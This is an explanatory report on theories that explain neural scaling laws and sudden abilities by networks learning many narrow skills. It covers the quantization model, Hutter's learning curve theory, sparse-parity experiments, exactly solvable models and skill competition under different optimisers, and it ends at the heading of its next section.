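# Models that explain neural scaling laws by the accumulation of many narrow skills

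## Scaling laws, sudden abilities and the question they raise

A neural scaling law describes how a neural network's average error falls along a smooth curve as the resources used to train it grow. These resources are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of data, and the number of training steps. Individual abilities, however, can seem to appear suddenly. Networks may fail at a task at every size up to a certain point and succeed at the next size up, a pattern researchers call emergence. One family of models explains both observations by assuming that networks learn a very large number of small skills, each of which helps on a small share of the data. Most of the evidence for and against this explanation comes from language models.

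### Loss

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, measured in nats.

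Suppose a model makes three predictions and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, and the average is 1.80. If further training supplies what the model lacked on the third token and raises its probability to 0.5, the average drops to 0.50, although the other two predictions have not changed. A real evaluation averages over millions of tokens, so an improvement confined to one kind of token barely changes the result.

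Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss and carries the same information. An average loss of 1.80 nats is a perplexity of about 6, as if the model were choosing among six equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare different developers' models.

The loss cannot reach zero, because text does not fully determine its own continuation. For example, nobody can predict the digits after "my phone number is" from the words alone. Scaling can reduce only the excess loss, the part above this unavoidable minimum. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) writes the total loss as the minimum plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model gets more parameters and one that shrinks as it gets more data.

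### Power laws and Zipf distributions

A quantity y follows a power law in x if y = c·x^(−α) for some constants c and α. Doubling x then multiplies y by 2^(−α), whatever the starting value of x. With α = 0.5, y halves whenever x quadruples, whether x goes from 1 to 4 or from one million to four million. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log c − α·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. Researchers therefore plot scaling laws on these axes, and the steepness of the line is the scaling exponent. If the loss has a floor, only the excess loss above it gives a straight line, while the total loss flattens as it approaches the floor.

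A Zipf distribution is a power law in rank. If the words in a large body of text are sorted from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank k is roughly proportional to 1/k, so the tenth word appears about a tenth as often as the first. Other Zipf distributions have different exponents. Later arguments depend on the tail of the distribution. When frequency is proportional to 1/k², for example, everything beyond rank 10 makes up about 6 percent of the total and everything beyond rank 100 about 0.6 percent, so the share left after the first n items is itself close to a power law in n.

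The best-known measurements for language models are those of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When the number of parameters N was the only bottleneck, the loss fitted (N_c/N)^α_N, with α_N about 0.076 and N_c a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. When data was the bottleneck, the same kind of formula fitted, with α_D about 0.095. A third exponent, α_S, was about 0.76 and describes how training shrinks the part of the loss that more steps can remove.

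These exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 0.95, and halving the loss through parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. The formulas also have no term for the floor, so the first two exponents describe the total loss. Subtracting a floor from the same data would leave a steeper curve, which matters when a theory predicts excess loss.

These numbers are now out of date. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how fast data should grow with parameters, and later researchers traced much of the disagreement to choices of method. As of 2026, developers still fit such curves to many cheap training runs to forecast the loss of an expensive one. They also use the curves to divide computing power between model size and data, as *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes.

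The smooth curve describes the best-tuned network of each size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many training configurations (learning rate and similar settings) they tried at each size. No scaling law was visible with 4 configurations per size. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. A bump in a measured curve may therefore be just a poorly tuned run.

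These fits don't explain why the curve should be a power law. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, and hoped for a theory that would underlie them as statistical mechanics underlies thermodynamics. They also warned that a smooth loss curve might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it.

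### An abrupt change during training

The formation of induction heads is a well-studied change of this kind. An attention head is a component of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

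The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first copies into each position information about the token just before it. The second, the induction head, then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies what it finds there. Olsson and colleagues illustrated the effect with the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. Once the heads had formed, the model was much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

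To find when the change happened, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from having more text to look back on. Early in training the gain was under 0.15 nats. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there for the rest of training. The final value was nearly the same in a tiny two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise. One-layer models, which cannot build the two-step mechanism, showed neither change.

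The causal evidence is good for small models. Removing the induction heads removed much of the gain from context, and changing the architecture so that a single layer could do what induction heads do made the gain appear in one-layer models too. The evidence for large models is correlational and rests on about 15 snapshots per training run. Researchers also dispute how much these heads explain. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt, who attribute the ability to learn tasks from a few examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

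Induction heads form suddenly during training, which is different from an ability appearing suddenly as models get larger. Aoyama and colleagues could predict when induction heads would form from two training settings, the number of text passages per update and the length of each passage. Model size did not usefully improve the prediction across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, so induction heads are not an example of an ability that only large networks have. Other abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, have seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, though researchers dispute how much of the abruptness comes from the way tests are scored.

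### How the average can be smooth

When induction heads form, the loss curve shows a small bump. Olsson and colleagues found no other departure from the curve's steadily flattening shape during training, and they took the bump as a sign of how widely useful the copying rule is. They noted that learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic change to the same curve.

That remark suggests how the puzzle might be solved. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.00002 nats, however suddenly the network learns it. According to the 2020 formula, doubling a model of 1.5 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.12 nats. A drop that large would take about 6,000 such skills, so the individual steps would not be visible in the average loss.

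The sum of many small steps almost always looks smooth at a large scale, but it usually doesn't follow a power law. If every skill reduced the loss by the same amount and each extra parameter let the model learn the same number of skills, the loss would fall in a straight line on ordinary axes until it reached its minimum. To produce a power law, later skills have to reduce the loss by less, or take more parameters to learn, in a particular pattern. A theory of scaling has to explain where that pattern comes from. The premise that abilities appear suddenly may also be wrong, and most may improve gradually when measured finely enough.

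### Heuristics, algorithms and search

The puzzle raises a second question, about what kind of thing a trained network is. Discussing this question requires three terms.

A heuristic is a narrow rule that helps on some inputs but does not solve the task in general. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the sum 2534 + 7261 as an example. The rule "a number ending in 4 plus a number ending in 1 ends in 5" gives the last digit of this sum but not the others. A general algorithm works on every input of a given kind. Adding column by column and carrying, for example, gives 9795 here and the right answer for any other pair of numbers. A network could in principle memorise sums instead, but there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers alone, so beyond small numbers memorising becomes a very inefficient way to predict text.

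Whether a mechanism counts as a heuristic depends on the task. An induction head applies its rule to any A and B, even in random sequences absent from the network's training data, so it is a general algorithm for continuing repeated sequences. For predicting English, it is a heuristic that misleads in cases like "Mrs Potter".

Internal search is a computation inside the network that generates candidate actions or answers, evaluates them against a criterion and selects one. A chess network would be searching if it represented several possible moves in its activations, worked out the position each would lead to, and output the move with the best result. A network that went straight from a familiar pattern of pieces to a good move would not be searching, even if it played equally well.

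A search can find a plan without listing complete plans and discarding most of them. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns plans for them. It gives the example of someone with a tight calendar and many nearby shops planning a trip to the grocery store. The person first looks for a free hour and then picks a shop near where they will be at that time, so they never consider most possible plans. One reader, Oliver Sourbut, objected that the essay's definition was too wide because it seemed to include matrix inversion, a standard way of fitting a line to data. Matrix inversion solves every well-posed problem of its type without comparing candidate solutions. By the definition used here, it is a general algorithm but involves no search, so showing that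 a network has general algorithms does not show that it searches.

The second question is whether a capable network is just a large collection of heuristics, if scaling only adds narrow skills. The answer bears on how networks behave in unfamiliar situations. Heuristics should fail one by one as the conditions they rely on stop holding, while a network that searches for outputs that meet some criterion could pursue the same criterion by means it never used in training. Olsson and colleagues considered this second possibility and reported no evidence of an internal optimiser behind learning from context, at least in the small models where they could trace the mechanism. A smooth loss curve cannot settle the question, because one of the thousands of skills that contribute to it might itself be a general algorithm or a search.

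There are three broad views of what causes neural scaling laws. The first, which Michaud and colleagues set out in their quantization model, is that a network learns many independent skills, starting with the most often used, and that the loss follows a power law because how often each skill is needed follows a Zipf distribution. The second is that skills build on one another, so the order of learning depends on what each skill requires as well as how often it is useful. The third is that networks improve gradually on everything at once, and that the statistical structure of the data can produce a power law without discrete skills.

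## The view that networks learn many independent skills, the most used first

### A learner that only memorises

The simplest model of this kind contains no neural network. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) investigated what could make error fall as a slow power of the amount of data. Existing theory did little to explain the exponents below 0.5 that researchers were measuring on large networks, because the error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically falls as 1/√n or 1/n after n examples. Hutter conjectured that any explanation would need data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always something left to learn.

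In Hutter's model, every example has a single feature, such as a word, which determines the correct label. There are infinitely many features, and feature i appears in a share θ_i of the examples. The learner stores every labelled training example and labels a new example correctly only if its feature appeared in training.

After n examples, the chance that the learner has never met feature i is (1 − θ_i)^n. The chance that feature i comes up next is θ_i. Multiplying the two and adding over all features gives the expected error:

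E_n = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Features much more common than one in n add almost nothing to this sum, because the learner has almost certainly seen them already. The rest of the sum comes from features with a frequency of about one in n or lower. If the features follow a Zipf distribution, with θ_i proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−β) with β = α/(1+α). For α = 1, the error is about 0.89/√n, which is 9 percent after 100 examples and 0.9 percent after 10,000.

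Other distributions give different curves. The error falls exponentially if there are a finite number of equally common features, and roughly as 1/n if the frequencies themselves fall exponentially, which is still much faster than in large networks. Hutter also tried real text, the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but later the error fell faster than the fitted line because a book has a limited vocabulary and the learner eventually runs out of new words.

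Hutter called the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, but believed it captured a true reason for scaling with data. Its learner never generalises from one feature to a similar one, and Hutter did not consider scaling with model size or computing power.

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, looked inside networks that first memorise their training examples and then, much later in training, suddenly start to get unseen examples right. One network learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and Lieberum argued that this delayed jump, called grokking, is closely related to the sudden changes in ability that occur when networks train in general. If so, the many small steps hidden in a smooth loss curve would be changes of the same kind.

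### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues combined these two ideas in their quantization model. They define a quantum as an indivisible computational module, which might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. They took the name from Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The model rests on three hypotheses.

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of computations, facts and skills that a model must learn to reduce its loss. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
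2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order, the "Q Sequence". Well-trained networks learn them in that order, so performance depends only on how many quanta a network has learned.
3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law.

Under the first hypothesis, the quanta are a property of the problem, not of any particular network. Together with the second, it implies that a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one plus some further down the list, and that scaling never replaces an old skill with a different way of doing the same thing. Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete in this way.

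### From use frequencies to a power law

Let p_k be the use frequency of the k-th quantum in the sequence. The third hypothesis gives

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, included so that the frequencies add up to 1. The sum is finite only if α is greater than 0. Word frequencies that fall as 1/k sit exactly on the boundary, at α = 0, so an infinite list of quanta has to thin out at least slightly faster than the words of a text do.

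The derivation needs two more assumptions. Each prediction depends on a single quantum (such tokens are monogenic), so no token needs two skills at once. And learning a quantum always has the same effect, lowering the loss on the tokens that use it from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Since all the frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as

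L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The floor is a, and the excess loss is b − a times the share of tokens whose quantum the network lacks. For large n an integral approximates this sum. The integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

The excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned. Its exponent is α rather than α + 1 because the loss sums over all the unlearned quanta, and summing a power-law tail lowers the exponent by one.

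Skills probably don't all reduce the loss by the same amount when they are used, and Michaud and colleagues checked two alternatives. In one, a network that lacks a quantum guesses the token from its overall frequency, and a network that has the quantum predicts the token with certainty, so lacking a rarer quantum adds more loss on each token that needs it. The excess loss then contains an extra term proportional to n^(−α) log n, which bends the line slightly but matters less as n grows. In the other, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a constant factor, and the excess loss again follows an exact power law.

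So the result holds under some variation, but it would change if the benefit per use rose or fell as a power of rank. For instance, if the benefit shrank as k^(−γ), the exponent would be α + γ, and a measured scaling law would no longer be enough to determine the use frequencies.

### Parameters, data and training steps

Developers choose a network's number of parameters, training data and training time, but they can't directly set n, the number of quanta it learns. Relating n to each of these three requires a separate assumption.

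Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then learns about N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^(−α), so α_N = α. This result requires enough data and training time for capacity to be the only limit. It also requires that skills don't share parts, since later skills would then need fewer parameters.

To model scaling with data, they assumed that a network making several passes over a fixed training set of D examples learns a quantum if at least τ of those examples use it. About D·p_k examples use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn is the n-th, where D·p_n = τ. Solving for n gives n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The exponent α_D is therefore α/(α+1), the same as in Hutter's model, which corresponds to a threshold of one example. A higher threshold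 makes the curve less noisy, because learning a skill no longer depends on a single chance example.

The common threshold is a strong assumption. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data generated by several levels of rules. For one such kind of data, the error drops suddenly at a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of levels, and experiments with deep convolutional networks confirmed this. A skill with deep structure might therefore need far more examples than a simple one of the same frequency.

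When a network sees fresh examples throughout training, the number of steps can itself limit what it learns. The assumption is that learning quantum k takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k, because each update does less to improve a skill that helps on fewer examples. If the most common quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T·n^(α+1). After S steps the network has learned (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, so α_S = α/(α+1), the same as for data. This holds if the network learns all its quanta in parallel, each at its own speed. If it learned them one at a time, the times would add up, and the first n quanta would take a number of steps proportional to n^(α+2).

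Suppose α = 0.5. Learning 100 times as many quanta cuts the excess loss by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. This takes 100 times as many parameters and 100^1.5, or 1,000, times as much data, since the new quanta are that much rarer in the data. The table shows the totals, assuming for illustration that each quantum needs 1,000 parameters and 100 examples.

| Quanta learned | Parameters needed | Training examples needed | Share of predictions whose quantum is missing |
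|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 260,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 260 million | 0.8% |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 260 billion | 0.08% |

If each quantum cuts the loss by 2 nats where it applies, the excess loss in the three rows is about 0.15, 0.015 and 0.0015 nats.

In this model, parameters and data each limit how many quanta a network can learn, and the lower limit determines the loss. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so developers can trade one resource for the other. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out this trade-off. The model also treats skills as independent, although some build on others.

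### A test on artificial data

To test whether a real network could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task with the required structure, called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 random task bits. Exactly one control bit is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose subtask 7 uses task bits 12, 40 and 95. If control bit 7 is 1 and those task bits are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0, whatever the other 97 task bits are.

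Parity suits the purpose because knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help at all in guessing the parity, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100. Subtask k appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). With the main setting of α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000.

The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. To study the effect of parameters, the experimenters varied the width of this layer and trained on fresh examples, 20,000 per step for 200,000 steps. To study the effect of training steps, they tracked performance over a single run. To study the effect of data, they kept the layer at a fixed, large width, trained for several passes on sets of 10^4 to 5 × 10^6 examples, and recorded performance when the test loss was lowest. The smallest sets often contain no examples of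 the rarest subtask, and the largest contain nearly 300.

The data were built to fit the theory, but the networks learned the subtasks one after another without being forced to. The loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The same pattern appeared across network sizes and training set sizes, with each subtask having a rough threshold below which networks failed and above which they succeeded. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The curves were noisier for network size than for data, perhaps because the random starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

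The fitted exponents did not match the theory exactly. With α = 0.4, the theory predicts an α_S of 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. The experimenters traced the difference to learning times that grew as p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected.

That can only be part of the answer, because putting 0.81 into the formula raises the prediction only to about 0.35. Some of the rest probably comes from the list of subtasks being finite. The theory assumes an endless tail of rarer skills, but here the tail stops at number 500, the same problem as in Hutter's book. Going from 10 learned subtasks to 100 would cut the excess loss by a factor of 2.5 if the list were infinite. With 500 subtasks, it cuts the excess loss by a factor of about 4, which makes the curve steeper.

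The measured exponents also differed from the predictions at other values of α. The parameter exponent α_N, predicted to equal α, was too low when α was small and too high when α was large. The data exponent α_D was well above the prediction for small α. Michaud and colleagues attributed this to recording the networks before they had learned every subtask they could. When they also counted subtasks learned later in training, the number learned grew approximately as D^(1/(α+1)), as the theory predicts. The mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law in a network trained in the ordinary way, but α cannot be reliably inferred from a measured curve, even in a task designed for the theory.

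### An exactly solvable version

The quantization model assumes that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a simplified learner on the same task.

Their learner starts with a ready-made function g_k for each subtask, which gives the correct parity (+1 or −1) when the input belongs to subtask k and 0 otherwise. The learner's output is the sum of a_k·b_k·g_k over the subtasks it has room for, where a_k and b_k are adjustable numbers. Training only has to raise each skill's strength, R_k = a_k·b_k, from a small starting value to its target S. Because each input activates only one g_k, progress on one skill never affects another.

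The product of two numbers stands in for the two layers of a network, and it is what makes learning look sudden. The speed at which a_k grows depends on the size of b_k, and the reverse. While both are tiny almost nothing happens, and as they grow each speeds up the other. With a squared-error loss, very small training steps and ample data, the rate of change of R_k is

dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k)

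where η is the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau, a steep rise and a levelling off as R_k approaches S. If the learner had only a_k to adjust, learning would be fastest at the start and there would be no plateau.

In this solution, p_k appears only multiplied by time, so a skill that is half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed. The time needed to learn skill k is therefore proportional to 1/p_k, or k^(α+1). This derives from gradient descent what Michaud and colleagues had to assume.

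A skill that starts to improve a thousand times later than another also takes a thousand times as many steps to finish, so later skills are learned less suddenly. Far down the list, the gap between the starting times of neighbouring skills grows with position k only as k^α, while the time each skill takes grows as k^(α+1), so many skills are improving at once. The average loss still follows the power law, but treating each skill as either learned or not learned is an idealisation.

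Nam and colleagues recovered the quantization model's exponents, which are α for parameters and α/(α+1) for both data and training time. They added an exponent for computing power, which they defined as parameters times training time. With the best split between the two, the excess loss falls with an exponent of α/(α+2). For α = 0.5 this is 0.2, so a tenfold cut in excess loss takes 100,000 times the computing power, with 100 times the parameters and 1,000 times the training time. They also worked out how having a finite number of skills distorts the curve. At α = 0.1, the simulated loss visibly departed from a pure power law even with 50,000 skills.

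Real networks don't start with parity functions and must learn them. To compare such networks with their model, the researchers trained an ordinary two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a small version of the task, with five subtasks, 32 task bits and α = 0.6. They fitted the model to a network trained on a single subtask, adjusting one number for each resource, and then predicted when the network would learn each of the five. The fitted number for training time slowed learning in the model by a factor of 22. The number for data was 800 examples per skill, and the number for parameters, fitted in a separate test that varied the width, was 4 hidden neurons per skill. These last two are in effect measurements of the quantization model's τ and C. By this estimate, the network needs about 1,350 training examples to learn the most common subtask and about 17,700 to learn the least common.

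The predictions were good for when each skill appeared and worse for the details:

- The real network took longer to finish learning a skill, because several neurons contribute to it and some of them are slow.
- When a training set held only a few examples of a rare skill, the model learned something from them and the network mostly didn't, so its improvement with data was more abrupt than predicted.
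- Networks with few neurons gave variable results. Some runs spent their neurons on a rare subtask while a more common one went unlearned, which strict ordering by frequency does not allow.

In a separate test, the team trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on five subtasks with α = 0.9. The time each skill took to appear grew approximately as k^(α+1), as in the simplified model. Five skills are too few to show a scaling law in the total loss, so this test supports only the account of individual learning times. Support for the scaling law has to come from theory and from the larger experiment by Michaud and colleagues.

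### Proofs for gradient descent

Models that keep the skills apart by construction avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is that in a real network the same neurons could be useful for several skills, and learning one skill might disturb another. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that in one class of networks the skills separate on their own.

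They used a common theoretical set-up in which one network, the teacher, defines the correct outputs and another, the student, learns to reproduce them. The inputs are random vectors whose d coordinates are independent and normally distributed. The teacher has P hidden neurons. Each responds to its own direction in input space, at right angles to all the others, and neuron p has an output weight proportional to p^(−β). The student has m neurons and trains by stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts the network slightly after each example or batch. Learning a skill here means finding one of the teacher's directions.

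At the start, every student neuron points in a random direction, nearly at right angles to all of the teacher's. The researchers chose a response function that gives such a neuron very little information about which way to turn, so the student takes a long time to find the teacher's directions. The proof uses two facts to show that the student neurons don't interfere with one another. First, if the starting weights are tiny, the neurons barely affect one another during this search. Second, once a neuron has matched a teacher direction, that direction no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting the rest.

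Ren and colleagues showed that, with high probability, the student finds direction p at a time proportional to p^β, apart from logarithmic factors. It makes almost no progress on the direction until shortly before that time, and matches it almost perfectly shortly after. Matching direction p removes error proportional to p^(−2β), so the error remaining after the first n matches is proportional to n^(−(2β−1)). With α = 2β − 1, this is the tail sum of the quantization model. The student can learn about as many directions as it has neurons, so the exponent for width is α, as before.

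With a fixed learning rate, the exponent for training steps is 2α/(α+1), twice its value in the quantization model. In the quantization model, the use frequency p_k determines both how much learning a skill reduces the loss and how quickly the network learns it. In the teacher-student problem, every input involves every direction, but some directions contribute more than others. Learning a direction with weight a_p reduces the loss in proportion to a_p², but the speed of learning is proportional to a_p. The network therefore learns minor skills sooner, relative to how much they reduce the loss, than it does in the quantization model.

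Longer runs, however, reach directions with weaker signals, and the network needs a smaller learning rate to follow these reliably through the noise of individual examples. If the experimenter sets the rate in advance to suit the number of examples, the exponent falls to α/(α+1) and the two theories agree. For α = 0.5, it falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The same list of skills can therefore produce quite different curves depending on how the network trains, so a measured α_S is weak evidence about the list.

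In a simulation with 1,024 teacher neurons, 2,048 input dimensions and β = 0.8, the loss fell with computing power at slightly more than the predicted exponent of one third. The researchers attributed the difference to the finite number of neurons, which makes the list of skills finite too. The proof requires strong conditions, namely perpendicular directions, normally distributed inputs, very small starting weights and far fewer teacher neurons than input dimensions, and text doesn't come in this form. Still, the result removes one objection, that modellers merely assume independent skills and sharp transitions.

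### Emergence, forecasting and a list of parts

This view is appealing largely because it needs no special explanation for emergence. According to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a test should jump suddenly if the test depends on a single quantum, or on several close together in the sequence, and should improve steadily if the quanta it needs are widely spread. Srivastava and colleagues had already found both patterns in a large collection of language tasks. The explanation may be too flexible, since it can fit any curve after the fact. It becomes testable only when someone can identify the quanta behind a test without looking at the curve.

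The view also suggests a way to forecast abilities. If a network learns a skill used on one example in 10,000 once it has a certain amount of data, it should learn a skill used on one in a million with 100 times as much. Forecasting by model size also requires α. With α = 0.5, the rarer skill is about 22 times further down the list, so it should appear in a network about 22 times as large. These forecasts are difficult to make because the frequencies are hard to measure. Counting the sums in a body of text is fairly easy, but counting the passages where keeping track of what each character knows would improve the next prediction is much harder. The forecast also fails if the rarer skill needs more examples or more parameters than the common one, as a harder skill presumably would.

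Researchers who study how networks compute their answers have another reason to hope that this view is right. If it is, Michaud and colleagues wrote, understanding a network would amount to listing its quanta. One could then translate each quantum into something like ordinary computer code, study the code and eventually run it in place of the network. They compared this picture to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, in which a mind consists of many individually mindless agents. They made a first attempt at listing a network's quanta by grouping a small language model's predictions according to which parameters mattered for each.

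The list of quanta could be extremely long. If α were as small as the parameter exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models, the thousand most used quanta would cover about 43 percent of predictions, and the million most used only about two thirds.

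## The view that skills are learned in an order set by what they build on

In the quantization model, a network learns each skill independently, and how soon it learns one depends only on how often the data require it. But skills may compete during training, so that a network makes little progress on a rare skill while still learning a common one. Some skills may also build on others, as long division builds on subtraction.

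### Skills that compete

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time were proportional to 1/p_k. It began to improve quickly just as the network finished learning the common one. They named this pattern the Domino effect and proposed three models of it, each simpler than the last.

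In the Geometry model, a network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each skill has its own direction in this space, and the skill's level, s_i, is how far training has moved the network along that direction, from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned). The loss is the sum of p_i(1 − s_i)² over all skills, so each skill contributes to it independently. If there are at least as many parameters as skills, the directions can all be at right angles, so that moving along one doesn't change the levels of the other skills.

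Skills can still interfere with each other because of the optimiser, the rule that turns the gradient into changes to the parameters. For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction of change that would reduce the loss and how sensitive the loss is to that change. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to this sensitivity. SignGD uses only the direction and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount. Adam, a common choice for language models, behaves somewhere in between.

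Suppose a common skill pushes a parameter up with strength 0.9 and a rare skill pushes it down with strength 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the parameter moves up in proportion to the difference, 0.8. Under SignGD, it takes a full step up. As the network masters the common skill, that skill's push fades, and the rare skill then sets the direction. The network now learns the rare skill at full speed, because the size of a step doesn't depend on the strength of the push. In simulations with two skills, a very rare skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one under SignGD, and making it even rarer caused no further delay. Under plain gradient descent, its learning time grew roughly as 1/p.

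The Resource model describes the same competition without keeping track of directions. Let u_i = 1 − s_i be the part of skill i that the network still lacks. Then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ p_j u_j + N_0)

where η sets the overall speed and N_0 stands for effort that goes to waste, for instance on noise. Each skill gets a share of the effort that depends on how common it is and how much of it is missing. If nothing goes to waste, adding up the equation over all skills shows that the total left to learn falls at a constant rate. Learning n skills therefore takes a time proportional to n, however rare they are.

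The equation also determines how much the learning of different skills overlaps. When the network has learned 99 percent of one skill, it has learned 37 percent of a skill that is 10 times rarer and about 5 percent of one that is 100 times rarer.

The Domino model is the extreme case, in which each skill is far more common than the next and no effort is wasted. The network then learns strictly one skill at a time, and each takes the same time. Under a power law, however, neighbouring skills far down the list are almost equally common. With α = 0.5, skill 100 is only 1.5 percent more common than skill 101, so the network would learn many neighbouring skills together. In the Resource model without waste, the number of skills learned still grows in proportion to time.

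### The effect on the step exponent

Liu and colleagues write the frequency law as k^(−α), so their α is α + 1 in this report's notation, which the rest of this paragraph uses. The number of skills a Domino network has learned is proportional to the number of training steps S, and its excess loss falls as S^(−α). The step exponent α_S is therefore α, compared with α/(α+1) in the quantization model. For α = 0.5, cutting excess loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps in the Domino model, compared with 1,000 times as many in the quantization model. The parameter exponent α_N is α in both models.

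With plain gradient descent, learning skills one after another would be slower than learning them in parallel. The speed-up from learning them in sequence comes from an optimiser that takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is small.

The two exponents arise in different limits of the same equation. As the network learns, the sum in the denominator of the Resource model shrinks. Once the sum is well below N_0, each skill improves at a rate proportional to p_i, as in the quantization model. With a fixed N_0, a long run should therefore begin with an exponent near α and gradually move towards α/(α+1). Lowering the learning rate reduced N_0 in the simulations, so the usual practice of lowering the learning rate during training might postpone this change.

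Liu and colleagues also trained real networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam. The exponents for the best settings tended to fall between the two predictions, and no setting matched either one exactly. The optimiser is therefore a plausible reason why networks improve faster with training steps than the quantization model predicts. The finite list of subtasks probably matters too, because at α = 0.4 even the Domino prediction of 0.40 is below the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured.

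When there are more skills than parameters, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some skills help each other and others interfere. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/k (α = 0). The loss fell with an α_N of about 0.34, close to a value measured in large language models, whereas the quantization and Domino models predict zero. This is weak evidence that overlap between skills explains the measured value, because the prediction of zero assumes an infinite list of skills. With 1,000 independent skills, the share of predictions whose skill is missing falls with an average exponent of about 0.37 as the number learned goes from 10 to 250.

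### Skills that need other skills first

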